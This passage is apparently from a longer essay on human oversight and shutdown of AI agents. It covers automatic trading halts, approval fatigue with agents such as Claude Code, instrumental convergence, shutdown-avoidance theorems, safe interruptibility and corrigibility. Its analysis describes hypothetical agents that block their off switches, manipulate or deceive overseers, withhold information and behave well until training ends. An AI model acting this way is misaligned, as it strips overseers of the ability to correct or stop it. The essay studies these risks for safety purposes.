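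During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an automatic mechanism paused trading in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on an exchange run by CME Group. This mechanism, called "stop logic", briefly halts trading when there are too few orders to trade against. According to CME Group (2010), the E-Mini's steepest fall lasted three and a half minutes and ended at 13:45:28 Chicago time, when stop logic paused the contract for five seconds. Traders used the pause to enter, change and cancel orders, and the price then rallied.

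CME Group was an interested party, since it was defending its own market and urging regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. But in slides presented that month, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, also dated the start of the rebound to the stop logic (SEC and CFTC, 2010). The timing makes it plausible that the pause helped, though a single episode cannot show that the price would have kept falling without it. The pause also covered only part of the trouble, since the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010) deals separately with a liquidity crisis in individual stocks.

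The exchange's mechanism stopped trading before anyone had diagnosed the crash, which nobody could have done in five seconds. Knight's staff, by contrast, tried to understand the fault before stopping. Stopping first makes sense when a needless stop would do much less harm than letting a real fault continue. Suppose a needless five-minute disconnection costs a broker 1 million dollars, while five more minutes of a real fault cost 50 million. Disconnecting then has the lower expected cost if the chance of a real fault exceeds about 2 per cent.

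When machinery is much faster than its operators, the stop may have to be automatic. Automatic stops address the mismatch of time scales that worried Wiener, and US share markets now rely on them routinely. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes price bands around each stock. If the best bid or offer reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Broader "circuit breakers" halt the whole market. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examines the four such halts of March 2020.

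People still have to choose beforehand what an automatic stop measures, what threshold triggers it and how long the halt lasts. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a trade-press article, reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after a major news event. A price band also misses problems that don't move prices. AI agents do many kinds of work, and few of those kinds have a single number that reveals trouble as clearly as a price or a position does.

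### Why people leave the loop

Requiring a person to approve each step slows an agent down. An agent that carries out 200 steps of three seconds each finishes in ten minutes. If a person spends 20 seconds approving each step, the same job takes about 77 minutes, and the person can do little else during that time.

In some settings, there is no time for a person to approve each action. High-frequency traders profit by acting fractions of a second before their rivals, and air combat already strains the limits of human reactions. Communication can also be a problem. A remotely piloted drone needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and a drone submarine cannot request approval while keeping radio silence. Human operators also need training and pay, and routine drone flying is so dull that boredom contributes to accidents.

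Competition also pushes organisations to let machines act without approval, even when they would prefer to keep people involved. A company or an army that insists on approval may fall behind one that doesn't, so each may give up a little more control than it would without competitors. Fear of expensive failures discourages this, though it probably restrains established firms more than new ones with little to lose.

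That restraint is weaker when other people bear part of the cost. Knight paid for its own positions, but its orders also moved the market. The SEC found that in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and some other traders got worse prices as a result.

### Tools and agents

People could in principle use very capable AI and still keep the approval step. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than people do but leaves the driving to the user. In his terms, a "tool" and an "agent" both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely results and some alternatives, and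 lets the user choose. If the danger lies in carrying out the action, developers can build tools instead of agents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied the same year that Google Maps is an unusually easy case, because a driver knows what a road is and can see whether a route makes sense. A plan for developing a new medicine might have thousands of steps and far more consequences than anyone could read. The program would have to choose which consequences to report, and to choose well it would need a good idea of what people care about. Summarizing the plan therefore involves much of the same difficulty as giving a machine the right purpose. A person who approves a plan without understanding it provides little protection, even if the program never acts by itself.

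Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for long and unfamiliar plans. People can often judge a single step, such as a request to delete a folder, without understanding the whole plan. But they may then approve a series of ordinary-looking steps that together cause harm.

The essayist Gwern Branwen later added an economic objection. He argued that even if tools are safer, their users have strong reasons to turn them into agents, because an agent doesn't have to wait for a slow and expensive person. He also expected agents to become more capable than tools, because a program that can choose its own experiments, data and calculations can learn things that a program limited to answering questions cannot.

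This dispute is about automatic action, which is a different property from goal-directedness. A program that has learned to imitate a person may act without approval and never compare outcomes. But the two properties may not be entirely separate, because imitating a purposeful person in an unfamiliar situation may require a program to learn to reason towards goals too.

Developers are likely to build goal-directed systems anyway. People find it natural to describe a task by the result they want. A system that searches for ways to reach a result can also find methods that nobody would have shown it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, did this with its unexpected 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Reinforcement learning, a leading way to exceed human performance, is also framed as the pursuit of reward.

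People need the person and the machine to reach the goal together. A person could set the aim each morning and let the machine plan only for that day. Like any deadline, this limit gives less protection the faster the machine works.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, provides some evidence about Gwern's prediction. By default it asks its user to approve each action, which makes it close to Karnofsky's tool. If the user switches on automatic approval, the same model works as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some users may be adjusting the settings to their taste. The figures support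 Gwern's view that the pressure is towards agents, though they also show that many experienced users keep at least some manual approval.

### A person who is present but does not help

Keeping a person in or on the loop helps only if that person can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this harder. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. The hardest of these is taking over when the automatic system fails. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill to do so, and even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. A more reliable system gives its operators less practice and less reason to pay attention, so they are less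 prepared when it fails.

Sensible learning can lead people to over-trust a machine, or rely on it more than its record justifies. Each good result is evidence that the machine works, but 1,000 independent actions without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a machine that performs 10,000 more actions while nobody is watching would fail about 30 times. The record is also weak evidence about new kinds of task, which people often try next once they trust the machine.

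Frequent requests also lead people to approve actions by habit. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argued on his blog in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He preferred "auto mode", an Anthropic feature in which software takes over most of these decisions, but noted that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of the cases under discussion. To do better, a person would have had to stop the action in more than 89 per cent of those cases, which is difficult after hours of approving requests.

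There is less evidence that people review agents' permission requests badly than confident claims about fatigue suggest. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. A perfectly attentive user could approve just as many if at least 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. The important measure is the share of harmful requests that people approve, which cannot be worked out from the overall rate.

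Having a person who approves by habit may be worse than having no approver, if others relax their own checks because they believe someone is reviewing the machine's actions. The approver can also be blamed for a failure he had no real chance of preventing.

### How people supervise AI agents in practice

Anthropic studied millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, and measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it came not only from better models but also from users becoming more willing to leave the program alone.

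More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each action and instead step in when something needs redirecting. The higher rate is some evidence that experienced users are still watching.

The data on interruptions do not show that users step in soon enough. Users most often interrupted the program to supply missing context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous. Danger may have been rare, or users may have missed it, and data on only the interruptions that happened cannot distinguish between these explanations.

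Claude Code sometimes stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops don't require a person to be watching closely, but they depend on the model recognising its own uncertainty, so they offer no protection when it is confident and wrong.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73 per cent of them, with the share falling from 87 per cent on tasks of minimal complexity to 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements from limited context. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the shares may be quite different in other trades or with other companies' agents.

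Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an e-mail to a customer. But if each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. A person watching from on the loop can do little about those actions, since they are over before anyone can react. An agent could instead ask for approval only before irreversible steps, which at this rate would mean one request in every 125 actions. Its user would then have far less reason to approve by habit, but the software would have to recognise an irreversible step before taking it.

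## Why an agent with a goal has a reason to avoid being stopped

A car with a stuck throttle keeps accelerating after the driver lifts his foot, but it slows down if he shifts into neutral or turns off the ignition. Nothing in the car then looks for another way to keep the wheels turning. Similarly, Knight Capital's order router kept trading because its operators did not know what to switch off, and it did nothing to counter their attempts. A goal-directed machine could work against attempts to stop it, because being stopped can keep it from reaching its goal.

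A goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being stopped only if the agent has information about being stopped and can affect whether it happens. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley compares MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, with an imaginary agent called Robot. MuZero plays to win, but it has no information about its off switch and no way to affect it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Robot has information about its off switch and can disable it, so whether it shuts down also depends on its goal. An AI agent that can run code and send messages is closer to Robot than to MuZero.

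### From goals to self-preservation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the classic argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a more general form in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Omohundro's opening example, a chess-playing robot that "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take special precautions. Nobody programs the resistance in, and Omohundro thought such drives came from goal-seeking itself. He called them "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

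Bostrom's version is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Certain means raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list contains self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Applied to shutdown, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

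1. For most goals, in most situations, an agent is more likely to succeed if it continues to run.
2. Agents take the means to their goals.
3. Most agents will therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

The agent need not fear death or value its own existence. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of delivering a coffee if nobody stops it, and a 20 per cent chance that somebody presses its off button on the way. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it blocks the button first, the chance rises to 0.9. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the general rule is

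gain from interfering = (reduction in the chance of a stop) × (value of running on − value of stopping) − cost of interfering

The coffee robot gains 0.2 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.18 by blocking the button, before subtracting whatever it loses by doing so. It therefore does better by blocking the button as long as that loss is less than 0.18.

The formula also shows how an unbounded goal strengthens the reason to avoid being stopped. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it loses nothing by stopping. The sorcerer's broom, with a 0.99 chance that its cauldron is full, can gain at most another 0.01 by continuing, so a small penalty would deter it from interfering with a stop. A machine that earns a point for every paperclip can always gain more by continuing, so it always has a reason to avoid being stopped.

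The second premise is harder to defend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the wider argument that AI systems will seek power. He points out that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that certain means would help agents achieve their goals with the claim that agents will pursue those means. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

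In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies this point to the off switch. An agent may have several goals, and stopping may best serve some of them, such as respecting what people want. Suppose the coffee robot also loses 0.5 for blocking a button that people want to use. Blocking then changes its score by 0.18 − 0.5 = −0.32, so it leaves the button alone. To predict whether an agent will resist, one would need to know all its goals and how much weight each has, and the claim that survival helps with most goals, taken one at a time, doesn't include that information.

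Clark, who defends the argument, concedes that it establishes "an incentive, not a prediction". But he argues that a benevolent goal protects the switch less than one might expect. As an invented example, suppose an agent values the welfare of 10 million people equally, and five of them control its switch. The agent has an overwhelming reason not to harm the population. But if it manipulates the five so thoroughly that it destroys all their welfare, the total falls by only one part in two million. The agent can make up that loss by doing its work very slightly better without interruptions.

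Clark assumes that the agent simply adds up welfare, that the harm stays with the overseers, and that the agent sees no value in being open to correction. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the agent expects to make mistakes that the five overseers would catch, losing their oversight harms all 10 million people. Clark accepts that this would undo his result. His argument is still a useful warning about Thorstad's objection, because general kindness may do little to protect a switch that only a few people control. The agent needs to care about people's ability to use the switch, or doubt its own judgement enough to want them to have that ability.

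### Counting possible goals

Bostrom's thesis covers a "wide range" of goals, which is vague. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made it precise for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies have in common when the rewards vary.

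They defined the power of a state as, roughly, the best score an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Power in this sense means having options. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down has no options and stays in a single state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

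Turner and colleagues determine what "most" reward functions favour by counting the ways a set of rewards can be assigned to the states. Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in any of three rooms or in the shutdown state. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four places in 24 ways. The shutdown state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the assignments.

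The general theorem covers much more complicated environments. In Pac-Man, for instance, if the ghosts catch the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual scoring.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite models, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and agents in most real tasks can observe only part of their situation. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relaxed the optimality requirement and found similar tendencies in many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's objective can redirect its choices towards other outcomes.

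Neither result shows that the reward functions people give to machines resemble a random selection. Thorstad shows how much depends on this assumption with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. With three rooms and 100 such states, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 out of 103 cases on average, so by the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to enter it.

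Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem can respond in two ways, neither of which helps them. If they accept the result, designers can easily remedy the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they give up counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals much about that agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean that he might easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of arrangements in which he prefers a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

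J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, uses decision theory to criticise convergence. Clark reports Gallow's finding that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards keeping those desires unchanged and towards choices that leave them more choices later, but are not guaranteed to act on these biases. Gallow did not find a similar bias towards survival, and concluded that people should not give "better than even odds" to such an agent choosing to promote its own survival. Thorstad adds that, on Gallow's account, even a bias towards having more options need not favour taking power from people, since a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

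These objections seriously weaken the claim that almost any possible mind would resist shutdown, and the best reply is to drop it. Clark observes that if a goal requires an agent to operate for some time, shutting it down early makes success less likely, whatever other goals were possible. People choose a machine's objectives to get work done, not by shuffling numbers, and unfinished work usually requires a running machine. Dreamland has no bearing on a coffee robot, because the robot can't deliver coffee there. The first premise is therefore more secure for the machines people want to build than for goals in general. It doesn't establish whether a useful machine will interfere with its off switch, since the people who train it also have preferences about that.

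### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines what training changes. It starts from the fact that an agent's behaviour in training can fit more than one goal. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. An agent with the goal of reaching the coin and one with the goal of reaching the end would both have earned full reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

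Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that fit the training equally well the training-compatible set. They then consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or go on to other states, none of which it met in training. Their proof has three steps:

1. Rewards in states that the agent never visited make no difference to its score in training, so one can exchange two of those rewards and still have a goal that fits.
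2. In their model, shutdown pays its reward once, while a state to which the agent can keep returning pays again and again. If a goal favours shutdown, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and such a state therefore produces a goal that favours going on.
3. With *n* states of this kind, every goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* counterparts that do not. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of these goals avoid shutdown.

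With one state the share is at least a half, and with nine it is at least 90 per cent. To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the set. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent gives enough weight to the future. They present these assumptions as simplifications for later work to examine.

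Thorstad disputes the model's assumption that the choice is random. A decent person who finds a pet albino snake unattended walks away, even if he has never been in that situation before. He could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children, but these options hardly make him less likely to leave it alone. If agents learned goals in the way the model assumes, the chance of walking away would be at most a half, and would fall as the number of options grew. Present systems don't behave this way, since a language model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Thorstad expects a well-trained agent to apply what it has learned about requests to stop to new situations in much the same way.

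This objection shows that *n*/(*n* + 1) should not be read as a forecast for a real system, but it is less conclusive about what training teaches. Thorstad himself agrees that developers might improve safety by including plenty of shutdown requests in training. An agent that has been rewarded for completing thousands of tasks, and has rarely been asked to abandon one, may learn to finish the task. Generalising well would then make it more persistent in new situations.

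Good behaviour in training is also ambiguous evidence of whether a system would accept being stopped. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with unwanted goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise it for doing otherwise, and might seek power more directly once it detected that training had ended. A spotless record would be equally consistent with a system that accepts being stopped and one that is waiting for training to end before it resists. But this argument assumes that the system has acquired far-reaching unwanted goals and can tell when training is over, and the ambiguity of the record does not establish either assumption.

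### Thornley's first theorem

Thornley starts with an agent that already prefers one outcome to another and asks what it will do about a shutdown button. This approach avoids counting goals. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Each action changes only the probability of a press. Suppose the probability is 30 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press, and 80 per cent if it tries to cause one.

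Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof needs six assumptions:

| Thornley's assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which others are available. |
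| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | If two courses of events differ only in whether the agent tampered with the button, it does not care which one happens. |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects that the agent finds equally good makes no difference to it. |
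| Transitivity | If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. |
| Better Chances | If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B, and the reverse also holds. |

The proof is fairly intuitive. The agent does not care about tampering as such, so the three actions differ for it only in how likely they are to lead to a press. Preventing a press gives it a 90 per cent chance of the outcome it prefers, compared with 70 per cent for leaving the button alone and 20 per cent for causing a press. The agent therefore chooses prevention under Better Chances. The size of its preference doesn't matter, because in this simple setting it loses nothing by interfering.

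The theorem covers more than agents that maximise expected utility, but it applies only if the agent has a preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley uses a second theorem to argue that useful agents often will have one. His example is an agent that discovers facts and can find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. Suppose the agent prefers more facts to fewer within runs of the same length, and for any two prospects either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Then it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30.

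A third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to influence whether it is shut down. An agent that would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first may also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. Agents need some patience to be useful, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up to influence the button. So if interfering required a modest sacrifice, that would deter the broom, but we can't rely on it to deter agents in general.

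Thorstad's main reply is that preferences can depend on a request. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it if he says to. Thornley's theorem compares outcomes but does not include whether somebody has told the agent to stop. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may request a shutdown.

The request could change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, so an agent that cares about the result may expect to do better by stopping. Suppose the agent values normal operation at 10, a shutdown at 0 and a disaster at −1,000. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent, continuing is worth about 9, so it prefers to continue. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 5 per cent, continuing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so it prefers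 to stop. Second, the agent may object to disobeying a request, whatever the consequences. The assumption that tampering makes no difference to it is then false, and the theorem no longer applies.

Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering with their shutdown button, but doubted that anyone could be confident of the result. Developers could reward an agent for not blocking a person's path to the button, but it might learn to avoid only that method. It could still make a decoy button, enlist another agent or talk people out of pressing the real one. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it had much more to gain than it ever did in training. Thorstad answers by comparing agents to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but will not eat him. He argues that developers need to train this special aversion only if the agent would otherwise ignore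 urgent requests and let a catastrophe happen.

Both ways a request could work have limits. An agent changes its estimate of disaster only if it thinks the person may know something it does not. If it is sure of its own judgement, it can treat the request as a mistake. The request also has to reach the agent before the agent interferes. A dog that eats out of its owner's sight never hears the command, and an agent could similarly hide the information that would lead people to ask it to stop. Wiener thought people might lack this information because machines are fast, but an agent with a preference about the button could also have a reason to withhold it.

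### From reluctance to catastrophe

Even an agent that would rather keep running may do little about it. Thorstad distinguishes between finding power useful, pursuing some of it, and pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control. An argument that an agent will do the first does not establish that it will do the last. Most people work for money, for example, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

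In the paper on shutdown, Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have. An agent with even a moderate concern for people could resist a pointless interruption and still accept a stop that prevents human extinction. To conclude that it would also resist that stop, we have to assume that it cares very little about people or that its other goals outweigh its concern for them. Thorstad is right that the general convergence thesis supports neither assumption.

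His standard is existential catastrophe, however, and a machine can do serious harm well short of that. Knight Capital lost about 10 million dollars a minute, so an agent in the router's position that delayed its operators by ten minutes would have cost them some 100 million, even without seeking power over anybody. Concern for people also restrains an agent only if it recognises that it is harming them. A machine with a colourful imitation of the right purpose may calculate that everything is going well, and that is when people most need to be able to stop it without its agreement.

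*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the convergence thesis. In many situations an agent's options have no clear ranking by power, so the thesis predicts little about what the agent will do. According to the paper, the predictions become more useful if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, an agent that shows no interest in power during ordinary office work provides only limited reassurance about how it would behave with much more power within reach.

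The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise. Continuing to run helps with most unfinished work, but an agent will interfere with its off switch only if it can affect the switch, accounts for this when planning, and has no other goal that outweighs the gain from staying on. Philosophical argument cannot establish how often trained systems meet these conditions, but experiments on current models provide some evidence.

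Developers can also change the conditions. They can put the switch where the agent cannot affect it, which reduces the first term of the formula to zero. They can ensure that the agent loses something by interfering, though Thornley's third theorem suggests that a patient agent may accept the loss. Or they can try to remove the agent's preference for running longer. Thornley proposes doing this by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, but Thorstad thinks this would reduce performance too much.

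## Interruptibility and corrigibility defined

If a machine can learn from interruptions or plan for them, people's ability to stop it depends partly on its design. In the 2010s, researchers began to define the properties an agent needs for people to be able to stop it, so that they could prove that a given design has them or show that it doesn't.

In the ordinary sense, interruptibility means that people can halt a running system in time. *Safe interruptibility* is a technical property of learning agents, and means that being interrupted does not teach an agent to seek or avoid interruptions. *Corrigibility* is an agent's broader disposition to accept and assist correction, including shutdown, by those responsible for it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats the problem of safe interruptibility as one part of corrigibility.

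### The warehouse robot

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gave the example of a warehouse robot that learns the wrong lesson from the people who look after it. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for bringing in boxes from outside, which matters more to its owner. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip. If the robot picks one job a day before it knows the weather,

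expected reward outside = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Sorting earns 0.6, so a robot that learns from these results stays inside and leaves the more important boxes in the yard. The learning method treats the person with the red button like any other fact about the job, such as a slippery floor. Here the robot only avoids the place where people stop it, but if it could reach the button, it might learn in the same way to disable the button. If interruptions brought more reward than the work did, the robot would learn to invite them.

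Orseau and Armstrong expect that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data would introduce a bias of its own. For example, if people mostly step in when the robot is about to drop something, the remaining data would make the robot look more careful than it is.

Their remedy starts by changing what an interruption is. Instead of altering the robot's surroundings, the operator temporarily replaces its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. While the interruption lasts, the robot follows an interruption policy such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff", and afterwards it returns to its own. In symbols,

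chance of an action = θ*I* × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ*I*) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

where *I* is the chance that the present situation calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has sent a signal, and θ is the chance that the agent then obeys.

An agent is safely interruptible if the policy that interruptions override still becomes, in the long run, as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. A robot with this property goes out again even after people have carried it in from the rain a hundred times, because an uninterrupted trip earns a reward of 1. It also stops when the operator makes it stop, but it plans as if it won't be interrupted again.

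### Q-learning and Sarsa

Some common learning methods already have this property and others don't. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard forms of reinforcement learning that differ in one term. Both keep an estimate, called Q, of the total reward that follows from each action in each situation. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

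Sarsa target = reward + γ × (Q of the action that the agent actually takes next)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, a short delay makes little difference. Suppose the robot steps outside, which earns no reward in itself. On a dry day it then carries a box, for a reward of 1. On a wet day it is interrupted and has to stop, for a reward of 0. Q-learning estimates the value of stepping outside from the best action available next, so its estimate settles at 1 whatever the weather. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, which earns 1 on half the days and 0 on the others, so its estimate settles at 0.5. As a result, a robot using Q-learning goes outside, while one using Sarsa stays in.

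Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When the operator interrupts, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. The estimate then rises to 1, as in Q-learning.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. If people stopped the robot on every trip outside, it would never learn the reward for carrying a box. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions at first and raise θ towards 1 over time. Under one of their schedules, θ after *t* steps is 1 − *c*/log *t*, where the designer chooses a value of *c* no greater than 1. With *c* = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but lets the agent explore less. With either choice, the button is least reliable early in training,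 when the agent has learned least.

### An agent that knows about the button

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The proof shows that intelligence alone need not lead to resistance, but it treats the interruption as part of the agent, and the world the agent reasons about contains no button, wire or operator. Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the approach works only if the agent's possible states of the world leave out both the agent itself and the shutdown signal. MuZero's model of the world also left out its off switch.

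If the warehouse robot also has a weather forecast, a manual that describes its remote control, and the ability to plan, it can work out before the first shower that a trip is worth 0.5 with the receiver plugged in and 1 with it unplugged. A rule about how to learn from past interruptions doesn't help, because the robot hasn't been interrupted yet.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has already written a correct reward function, and they want to keep human interventions from distorting what the agent learns from it. Their result is a poor answer to Wiener because, if the reward is wrong, safe interruptibility preserves the mistake. A safely interruptible version of Wiener's bottle factory would go back to overproducing after every stop.

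Orseau and Armstrong name two further gaps themselves. The first is scheduled interruptions. If the operator switches the robot off every night at two, the robot should put down its box five minutes earlier. But a safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption will come, so it has no reason to prepare for one, and they suspect that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. The second is that they did not know whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible. They give the example of policy search, which adjusts the policy directly without a table of estimates. Most reinforcement learning on language models is now of this kind.

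### Four requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had started from the opposite assumption, that programmers will probably get the goal wrong the first time. They also assumed an agent capable of noticing that its programmers want to change it. They call such an agent corrigible if it meets at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
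2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents, which must be corrigible too.

Only the first is about the moment when somebody presses the off switch. The second protects the information people need to decide when to press it, which Wiener thought they would usually lack. The third deals with wear and accidents. The fourth is needed because an off switch achieves little if the program has already handed its work to another program without one.

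An agent that loses points for lying, blocking the button and so on would look for methods that the penalty misses, as Thornley also feared. Soares and colleagues compare the use of such penalties to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, and would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for such methods.

They also doubt that uncertainty about its goal makes an agent corrigible. Suppose its goal is to satisfy people's inner feelings, and it is unsure what does so. The programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are unhappy. The agent might instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about the facts its goal refers to, but not about the programmers' mistaken formula for finding them.

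### The button model

To study the problem in miniature, Soares and colleagues reduce it to three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, U<sub>N</sub>, which may be flawed, and one that rewards shutting down, U<sub>S</sub>. The task is to combine them so that the agent

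- shuts down if somebody presses the button;
- has no reason to prevent a press;
- has no reason to cause one;
- has reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands as well;
- otherwise pursues U<sub>N</sub>.

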